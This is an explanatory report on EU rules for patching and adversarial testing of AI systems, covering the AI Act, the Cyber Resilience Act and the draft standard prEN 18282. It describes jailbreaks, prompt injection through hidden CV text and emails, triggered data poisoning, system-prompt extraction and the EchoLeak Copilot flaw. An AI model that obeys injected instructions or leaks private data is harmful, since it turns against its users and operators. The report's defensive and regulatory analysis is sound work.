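# Security patching and adversarial testing duties in AI regulation: what the rules require and how far they reduce vulnerability

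## How does fixing a weakness in an AI model differ from patching software?

Security patching means changing software after its release to remove a known weakness. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. Both were ordinary parts of computer security before lawmakers and standards bodies began to ask AI developers for them. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, requires AI systems in high-risk uses to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses this duty in detail. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to supply security updates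 and patches "where possible".

The qualification exists for a technical reason. A vulnerability is any weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit. Some vulnerabilities in an AI product are coding mistakes, which a programmer can remove by changing the software with a patch. Others are tendencies of a trained model. Developers can mostly only mitigate these, making an attack harder or less harmful without removing the weakness. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, are mitigations.

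### The layers of an AI product

An AI assistant has several layers, often built by different companies, and an attacker can target any of them.

Much of an AI product is ordinary code, including the website or app, the login system, the database connections and libraries written by others. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that AI inherits many weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain. This code also handles the model's output, and if it runs that output as a command without checking it, anyone who can influence the output can influence what the software does.

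A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to calculate the most likely next fragment of text (a token) from all the text so far. Developers produce these weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They train the model first on huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and then on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings, which make it helpful and teach it to refuse some requests. An attacker may tamper with the training data or craft inputs that the model handles badly. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

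The system prompt consists of plain-language instructions, such as "act as a concise financial assistant", that the product's builder places ahead of whatever the user types. The model processes both as one stream of text. Attackers try to override the system prompt or make the model reveal it, since some firms regard their prompts as trade secrets. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models.

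Most products also have filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Many filters are language models too, so attackers can fool them, sometimes with the same inputs that fool the main model. Products can also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox, a company database or a program that runs code. An agent is a system that calls such tools in a loop and feeds each result back to the model. The tools largely determine how much damage a fooled model can do.

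Securing the developer's own computers, which hold the weights and the training data, is a separate matter from fixing the model. They need the same defences as the computers of any company with secrets, including access controls, separate development environments and staff privileges limited to what each job requires. Stealing the weights does weaken the model indirectly, because someone who knows them can mount stronger attacks than someone who can only type questions.

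### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. The best-known cases involve images. Nolte and colleagues explain that altering a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can change a model's answer. Researchers have also altered stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards and give help its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe two reasons why jailbreaks are possible. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model can understand some requests that its safety training did not cover. Developers also train a model towards several aims at once, and an attacker can use one aim, such as following the user's instructions, to override another.

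In a jailbreak the attacker is the user. In prompt injection the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article of December 2025 by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. An applicant adds invisible text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats it as an order. (Many writers also speak of direct prompt injection, in which the user's own input overrides the system prompt.)

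Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters some of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, either in general or only when a particular trigger word appears, which makes the change hard to spot. Developers collect text from a huge number of public sources, some of which can be tampered with. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where public data came from.

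Other attacks extract information. An attacker can query a model until it repeats passages from its training data, including email addresses and telephone numbers, or can work out whether a given person's record was in that data. Researchers have also recovered the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models through queries alone.

These attacks require different kinds of access. A jailbreak requires only access to the chat window, a prompt injection requires control over something the model will read, and poisoning requires influence over the training data. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. A claim that a system is secure means little without one.

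Even then it can be unclear what counts as an attack, whereas an engineer who receives a crash report rarely has to wonder whether the crash is a defect. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a 2022 workshop convened by Georgetown and Stanford researchers, gives the example of sunglasses, which can defeat a face recognition system but which people also wear for the sun.

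### How a software patch gets from report to installation

When a researcher finds a coding mistake in a company's product, the usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the researcher reports the weakness privately and publishes it after an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into phases from discovery to deployment.

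The finder sends the vendor a report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. An analyst at the vendor confirms the flaw and ranks it against other work. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), only authorised organisations may assign these numbers. Large vendors such as Microsoft generally number the flaws in their own products, according to CERT/CC's *What is CVE?*.

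Next a programmer finds the faulty lines and changes them. Testers confirm that the reported attack now fails and that the rest of the product still works. The vendor then releases the patch with a public advisory. Users need to install the patch quickly because attackers also read advisories.

Customers do the remaining work. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes what a careful organisation does. It obtains the patch and checks that it is genuine, since a tampered patch is itself an attack. It may try the patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, and some patches take effect only after a restart. Afterwards the organisation verifies the installation and keeps monitoring, because someone may restore an old, vulnerable version of the software from a backup.

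Patching software can be slow, risky or impossible. The vendor may have stopped supporting the product, in which case no patch will come. Equipment on which human safety depends may need months of testing and certification before anyone can change it. A patch can also disrupt operations or open a new hole while closing the old one. Still, Souppaya and Scarfone hold that installing a patch or a corrected version is the only response that can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing some function of the software. Other responses either leave the flaw in place, as a firewall does, or take away a function, as switching off the affected feature does.

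### How a developer repairs a jailbreak

As with a software flaw, the developer's staff first try to reproduce a reported jailbreak. This is harder than with conventional software because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The team has to run the prompt many times, and with many rewordings, to learn whether the weakness is broad or limited to an odd phrase. They will not find a faulty line of code, because such vulnerabilities, according to Musser and colleagues, come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm.

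The team must then choose a remedy, or more likely a combination. A filter is the quickest because it can be deployed without changing the model. The crudest filters block known phrases, but David C advises being wary of these because an attacker can rephrase in endless ways. A filter that is itself a trained model can catch wordings that are not on any list, though attackers will try to deceive it too.

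Retraining changes the model itself. The developer adjusts the weights using examples of the attack paired with the desired refusal. Musser and colleagues caution that this can be expensive, may not be feasible, and can make the model worse at harmless tasks.

Restricting access changes who can use the model and how, but not the model itself. The developer can suspend accounts, verify identities, limit the number of queries or withhold technical settings that help attackers. These restrictions also burden legitimate users.

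Whatever the choice, the developer has to check whether the attack still works in a slightly different form, and whether the model has started to refuse harmless questions, such as one from a chemistry teacher, or become worse at unrelated tasks. A software tester can often answer such questions with a yes or a no, but for an AI model the results are rates, and improving one may worsen another. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure resistance to attack together with accuracy and other qualities.

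ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model, repeat security testing, and give firms that build on the model early access to the update. Monitoring continues after release because an evaluation only measures a model's resistance to attacks known at the time.

Musser and colleagues foresaw that organisations would more often keep systems online with known weaknesses. A bank that knew of an unpatched flaw in its payment software would be under heavy pressure to fix it or shut the service down. If a weakness in an AI model has no complete fix, the organisation must decide how much risk to accept.

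### An error in code and a tendency in a model

Both kinds of weakness can sit in one product. Imagine an online shop whose assistant looks up orders and answers customers' emails.

The shop's programmer has mistakenly written code that pastes whatever a customer types as an order number straight into a command in SQL, the language programs use to address databases. A customer who types SQL instead of a number can then run their own commands. This type of flaw, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old and has a well-known fix, the parameterised query. The programmer passes the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command, whatever the customer types. Others can check the repair by reading the changed lines, searching the program for other queries built the old way, and testing the result.

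If a stranger emails the shop and asks for another customer's address, the assistant may send it. A programmer would find no mistake in the code, which delivered the email to the model as intended, and the model calculated likely next tokens. The model received the shop's instructions and the stranger's text in a single stream, and nothing in the calculation forces it to treat the first as orders and the second as content. The developer can train the model to give the shop's instructions priority, and the shop can put markers around the email to label it as data. Both steps make the model less likely to follow the stranger's request, but neither guarantees that the email will be treated only as data, as a parameterised query does for user input.

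NIST's experts, Vassilev and colleagues, call the mixing of data and instructions a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection, while the NCSC's David C calls the comparison dangerous. These views are compatible. The two flaws have a similar cause, but engineers who rely on the comparison may expect an equally good fix, and David C thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist. His view is a judgement about how present language models work rather than a proof, and it might not apply to a different kind of model.

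David C would rather compare the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a component that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The sensible response is to give such a component less authority. A model that is reading a stranger's email should have no powers that the stranger lacks. In the shop, ordinary code outside the model could refuse every lookup except for orders that belong to the verified sender of the email. A reviewer can check that code like any other, and it blocks this particular harm even though the model remains as easy to trick as before. However, an assistant under such limits can do less for its owner.

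### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how software patching can apply to an AI system. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language model security, says researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in April. It applied fixes on its own servers in May, according to the security firm Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious exploitation, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

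On paper, this is a conventional software flaw. Microsoft describes it in the public record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US national database rated it 7.5. The record classes it as a general injection flaw, and the Spanish advisory, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it under command injection, a category that long predates language models. Microsoft's scoring also marks an official fix as available.

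The record is less usual in two ways. It has a tag for services that exist only on the vendor's servers and a dash in place of a version number, so customers have no version to compare with their own. It also contains no description of what Microsoft changed.

Willison regards EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He attributes such attacks to a combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to text from a hostile source, and a route for data to leave. If he is right, a vendor can completely close a given route in code, but the model would still tend to follow instructions in what it reads. That tendency could cause trouble again in any product that combines the three conditions. A CVE entry marked as fixed is good evidence that the reported route is closed, but weak evidence that the model is less likely to follow such instructions.

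### Who can make the repair

Microsoft could act alone because it ran the service. The situation is different when another firm builds a developer's model into its own product, and different again when people download the weights and run the model themselves.

| Repair | The developer hosts the whole product | Another firm builds on the developer's hosted model | Users download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
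| Patch to ordinary code | Developer | Each company, for its own code | Whoever maintains the surrounding software; users install it |
| Retraining | Developer | Developer; the firm may have to switch to the new version | Developer can publish a new version; users can also retrain their copy |
| Filter | Developer | Either company | Users, if they want one |
| System prompt and tool permissions | Developer | The firm that built the product | Users |
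| Restricted access | Developer | Developer towards the firm, the firm towards its customers | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

Hosting makes repair fast because the provider is both vendor and installer. A single change reaches every customer, so no machines are left unpatched. For this reason, Souppaya and Scarfone count a move to hosted software as a way of transferring risk. In exchange, the customer gives up some control and depends on the provider to make the repairs.

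When two companies share responsibility for a product, each controls part of the fix. In the shop example, the model's developer could train it to resist instructions in emails, but only the shop could decide which orders the assistant may look up. Musser and colleagues also note that where organisations have adapted a central model locally, a mitigation developed for one version may not work on the others. To deal with the split between companies, ETSI has developers supply updates to the firms that operate systems, which then deliver them to users. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it has to tell the operators, who have to tell the users.

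Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a better version and explain why they should adopt it, but cannot withdraw the old one. Users who dislike the safeguards can also remove them with further training. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers fit open-source models less well. It also requires developers to have contingency plans for security risks in systems they cannot update.

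## What must providers of high-risk AI systems and software products do under EU law?

Two EU laws adopted in 2024 set most of the duties. The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to manipulation, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to keep repairing their products after the sale. Many AI products will fall under both laws. Most of the security duties start only in December 2027 or later, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

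An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and covers AI systems that are such products or their safety components. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses the system professionally.

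### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15(1) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

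Paragraph 4 covers robustness, which means that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance by having a backup. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must also keep biased outputs from feeding back into its training.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples, data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

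A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is clearly an unauthorised third party. A paying user who jailbreaks the system is harder to classify, because the user is authorised to use it, but not in that way. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter because, in their view, cybersecurity includes protection against misuse.

The same scholars show that the Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by whether someone caused the problem deliberately. If images from a hospital's new X-ray machine confuse a diagnostic system, that is a robustness problem, but if someone alters an image to obtain a false diagnosis, it is a cybersecurity problem. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both and call the second kind "adversarial robustness", so an engineer's report on adversarial robustness is evidence about what the law calls cybersecurity.

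EU law is also inconsistent about whether cybersecurity covers accidental threats. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 includes them, yet the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as proof of compliance with Article 15, as far as they cover its requirements. Nolte and colleagues trace the split between robustness and cybersecurity to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The draft built on ethics guidelines from 2019, which had put resistance to attack under robustness.

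The split also affects how much a provider has to do. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against mishaps but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a somewhat lower standard for attacks. Nolte and colleagues think the reason may be that providers have more control over their own systems than over outsiders. The difference is still awkward for security, because attackers, unlike random faults, look for the weakest point.

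### Systems, models and "model flaws"

Apart from general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates AI systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. A model is only one component of a system, so Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a provider to assess each component and then combine the results. A good robustness score for a model therefore does not establish that the product complies, and a product built on an easily fooled model might pass if the code around the model prevents the harm. Nolte and colleagues want a formal method for evaluating whole systems, because defences in different components can depend on one another.

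Article 15 also distinguishes "system vulnerabilities" from "AI-specific vulnerabilities" without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people, and calling a vulnerability AI-specific if it would then disappear. The online shop in the previous section had one of each kind. Its SQL injection flaw would remain, because the fault is in the database code, but the assistant would no longer follow instructions in a stranger's email.

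The term "model flaws" is harder to interpret. The other four items on the list are attacks, but a flaw is a property of the model, and the term has no established meaning in machine learning. Software engineers usually use it to mean a coding error, but adversarial examples work even against models without coding errors. If "model flaws" meant only coding errors, the term would cover little of a model's trained behaviour. Nolte and colleagues argue for a wider reading that covers any flaw through which someone can exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

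Consistency over the lifecycle is just as hard to define. Researchers measure it by how much a system's accuracy or robustness varies over time, but the Act sets no acceptable level of variation and does not define "lifecycle". A model can also become less secure without changing, because attackers have learned more.

Researchers often calculate robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and on altered data, so a provider can make the same model look more robust by choosing an accuracy metric that gives a smaller difference. Nolte and colleagues call for research into such "robustness hacking".

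### How much risk the law accepts

The Act does not require full resistance to attack. Nolte and colleagues argue that it could not, because nobody can anticipate every type of attack. Nor can anyone guarantee complete protection against a known attack, because attackers adapt to each defence.

Article 9 treats security as a matter of risk management. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must balance these measures against the Act's other requirements and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Article 8 also requires it to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a defence that was appropriate at release can become inadequate once better ones are common.

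Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Providers choose these themselves, so the value of the test depends largely on which attacks they include and what failure rate they tolerate. Article 15 does not mention adversarial testing, which Article 55 requires of developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

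Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold, to check that it still complies. This monitoring might show the provider that a new kind of attack works. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. If the provider finds that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act does not set a minimum number of years for security updates.

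### The draft standard prEN 18282

The word "appropriate" is too vague for engineers to test a product against, and EU lawmakers left the details to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Other providers may use different methods but must justify them. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the AI standards by April 2025.

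The standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) sets out cybersecurity specifications for high-risk AI systems. Its introduction, contents list and many of its definitions are free to read. The German standards body, DIN, sells the full text from about €150 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

According to the contents list, a provider first describes the system's assets and operating conditions, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. It then chooses measures, tests them and documents everything. The chapter on measures closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). For each of the five attacks and flaws named there, it has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. A separate part covers generative AI.

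The draft's definitions provisionally settle some of the open questions. The draft describes a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, which can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour". This covers much more than coding errors and is close to the reading Nolte and colleagues proposed. The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name. The definition includes direct injection, so at least some attacks by users would count.

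The draft has a separate chapter on testing, with parts on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and red teaming. One part covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which belong in any threat model. Another lists the points in the life cycle that call for a test. The part on acceptance criteria, which must define when a test result is good enough, takes up less than one page of a document more than fifty pages long. That leaves little room for detailed thresholds, although the draft says it will provide "objective criteria".

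According to the introduction to the CEN and CENELEC draft, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and following the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. A provider that cannot reasonably use a given technique may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers on which an AI system runs, so a company could follow it fully and still have an unpatched database.

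Article 15 explicitly requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, for robustness, but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues consider this omission ambiguous. The draft covers both technical and organisational measures, but its annex of recommended organisational controls is not binding.

On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for enquiry, the stage at which national members and the public comment. Germany's comment period ended on 15 July. The catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, so providers cannot yet rely on the standard. The Commission would still have to cite it after publication.

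To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards may skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry succeeds. They will then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. A weakness that experts found in the draft standard prEN 18282 in the summer of 2026 may therefore remain in the published version.

CEN and CENELEC approved a quality management standard in June 2026, the first they had developed to support the AI Act (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). Their risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), entered its enquiry in May. The draft cybersecurity standard supplies methods for finding security risks but leaves the overall risk management process to the provider's wider system, so it depends on that process being sound.

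### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers cited late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that providers have more time but not materially less work.

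The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 9 and 15 unchanged, but it let the Commission limit these requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, and it moved machinery to a separate regime. It also replaced the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the Article 72 monitoring plan with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

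The Act will apply to a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model sold after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

This rule could discourage security repairs. If a provider retrains an old model in 2028 to resist a new attack, and the retraining counts as a significant change of design, the whole set of high-risk duties applies. A recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that give a law's reasons, explains the rule but does not mention security repairs. A cautious provider might therefore add a filter instead, or do nothing. Guidance from the Commission could settle whether such retraining counts as a significant change.

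### Patching duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, governs regular patching. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware, with or without AI, that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer and begin on 11 December 2027.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess its cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly. It must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written. Manufacturers also need a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a contact point that is not only a chatbot. Annex I of the Act also requires them to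 test and review the product's security regularly.

Security updates must be free unless the product is tailored to a particular business customer that has explicitly agreed to other terms. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each update must stay available for ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is longer.

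A software maker may patch only the latest version of its product if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. That condition may matter for AI products that run on customers' own machines. If the new version contains a larger model that needs a faster graphics processor, the maker cannot offer the upgrade in place of a patch for the old version.

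The reporting duty started earlier than the rest, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products that were already on the market. It concerns actively exploited vulnerabilities, those that a malicious actor has used. A manufacturer that learns of one must notify the responsible national computer security incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform. There are three deadlines:

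| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | That someone is exploiting the vulnerability, and the member states where the product is on sale, if known |
| Vulnerability notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the exploit, and measures that the manufacturer has taken or users can take |
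| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | The vulnerability's severity and impact, any information on the attacker, and details of the fix |

The last deadline could fall much later, since the period starts only when a measure exists. But the measure need not be a complete patch, which suits model weaknesses that developers can only mitigate. Severe incidents, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into the update channel, also require a warning within 24 hours.

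Weaknesses that researchers find in good faith are exempt from mandatory reporting, so the authorities will hear about a jailbreak that a criminal has used but may not hear about an identical one that a red team found first. Reports of weaknesses that have no fix yet are confidential. ENISA must prepare a technical report on trends every two years, based on the information it gathers.

The Act does not limit vulnerabilities to coding errors, and a recital refers to a malicious actor using a flaw in the product. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's files therefore seems to qualify. A trick that only makes a chatbot say something offensive probably does not, because the recital also presupposes a security breach that affects someone.

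### Products under both laws, and models offered only online

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can use compliance with that Act to show that a high-risk AI product meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

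Because of the third condition, a manufacturer that patches its code promptly but ignores data poisoning would fail to demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. Article 12 lets manufacturers prepare one set of documents instead of two. Accuracy and robustness remain separate duties under the AI Act. The European Union copied the Article 12 rule into the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact. Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, according to *Art. 12 CRA*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is nine days after the first high-risk duties begin to apply.

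A model that people can reach only through a website generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it is a service, not a product. The Act's recitals refer to the NIS2 Directive for software offered as a service. That directive deals with the security of organisations and covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. Lawmakers were still negotiating amendments to it in the summer of 2026.

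The position changes if the company also distributes an app, because the Act covers remote data processing that a product's manufacturer designed or commissioned and that the product needs for one of its functions. A recital gives the example of a mobile app that depends on the manufacturer's own online interface. A chatbot app that sends every question to its developer's model fits that description, so the Act probably covers the hosted model to the extent that the app depends on it. If the app's maker only rents access to another company's model, the model is probably outside the Act.

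The Act exempts free and open-source software if its maker does not earn money from it. It is unclear how this exemption applies to downloadable models, because the Act defines such software by its openly shared source code, and a model is distributed as a file of weights. A company that builds a downloadable model into a commercial product must exercise due diligence over it whether or not the exemption applies.

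A high-risk AI system must meet Article 15 of the AI Act whether customers install it or log in to it. An online-only system can therefore be required to resist attacks even when the five-year support period and the 24-hour warning requirement do not apply to it.

### An example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a small firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, and employers install it and run its model on their own computers. The program is high-risk because employment is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. It also comes under the Cyber Resilience Act because it is installed software.

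| Applies from | The firm's duty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, including those in copies already sold | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
| 2 December 2027 | Manage risks, test before sale and keep the remaining risk acceptable | AI Act, Article 9 |
| 2 December 2027 | Achieve appropriate cybersecurity, including against poisoning and manipulated inputs | AI Act, Article 15 |
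| 2 December 2027 | If another company supplies the model, agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs | AI Act, Article 25 |
| 2 December 2027, in effect | Monitor the tool after sale and correct it if it no longer complies | AI Act, Articles 72 and 20 |
| 11 December 2027 | Design the tool securely, fix vulnerabilities, supply free updates and state when support ends | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 |
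| 2 August 2030 | Bring older versions intended for public authorities into line | AI Act, Article 111 |

The Omnibus did not formally postpone Article 72, but in effect the article is delayed until December 2027, when the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start to apply. Systems sold before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The firm's duties therefore depend heavily on the release date. If the firm sells the tool in March 2027 and never changes it substantially, only the reporting duty applies, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities. If it launches the tool in January 2028, every duty in the table that has taken effect by then applies immediately. The firm would probably assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently requires an outside assessment body.

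Suppose the 2028 version has a faulty library for opening PDF files, which lets a malicious CV run commands on the employer's computer. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the firm to tell the library's maintainer and send employers a free patch, which they still have to install. If criminals are already using the flaw, the firm has 24 hours to warn the authorities.

Next, applicants discover that invisible text in a CV raises their ranking. The firm can only combine mitigations, such as stripping out invisible text, retraining the model and having a person check the rankings. Article 15 calls for such measures, and under Article 9 the firm must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should also keep watching for new versions of the trick under Article 72. It may have to report the trick within 24 hours, but this is less certain because an unfairly high ranking may not count as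 a security breach.

Finally, suppose a thief copies the model's weights from the firm's development computers. Both laws regulate this less thoroughly. The Cyber Resilience Act states that it does not aim to secure a manufacturer's whole network, and Article 15 covers the system the firm sells. The firm would have to report a severe incident if the thief also tampered with the next update. But if the thief only copied the weights, the firm might have nothing to report under Article 14, even though the copy would make it easier to devise attacks on every installed version of the tool.

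## What must developers of the most capable general-purpose models do under EU law?

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Their developers must attack their models, document the results, reduce any large-scale risks and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Code mentions patching only for the developer's own computers. For weaknesses in a released model, it requires repeated risk assessments instead.

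### Article 55 and the models it covers

Article 55, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the article does not define "adequate".

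The adversarial testing has to look for systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. A jailbreak that produces expert help with a biological weapon clearly matters, unlike one that makes a chatbot rude. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because an injected instruction that leaks one firm's emails is hardly systemic, but the same weakness in thousands of products might be. Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, has no condition about scale.

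Article 55 applies to a model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider whose model exceeds this threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can amend the criteria as technology develops, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing.

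The threshold may soon cover far more models than lawmakers had in mind. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and older models must comply by 2 August 2027. In the first year, the AI Office did not fault signatories of the Code that had not yet implemented all of it. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for the providers subject to that article.

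### How the Code of Practice relates to the law

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the third concerns Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is published.

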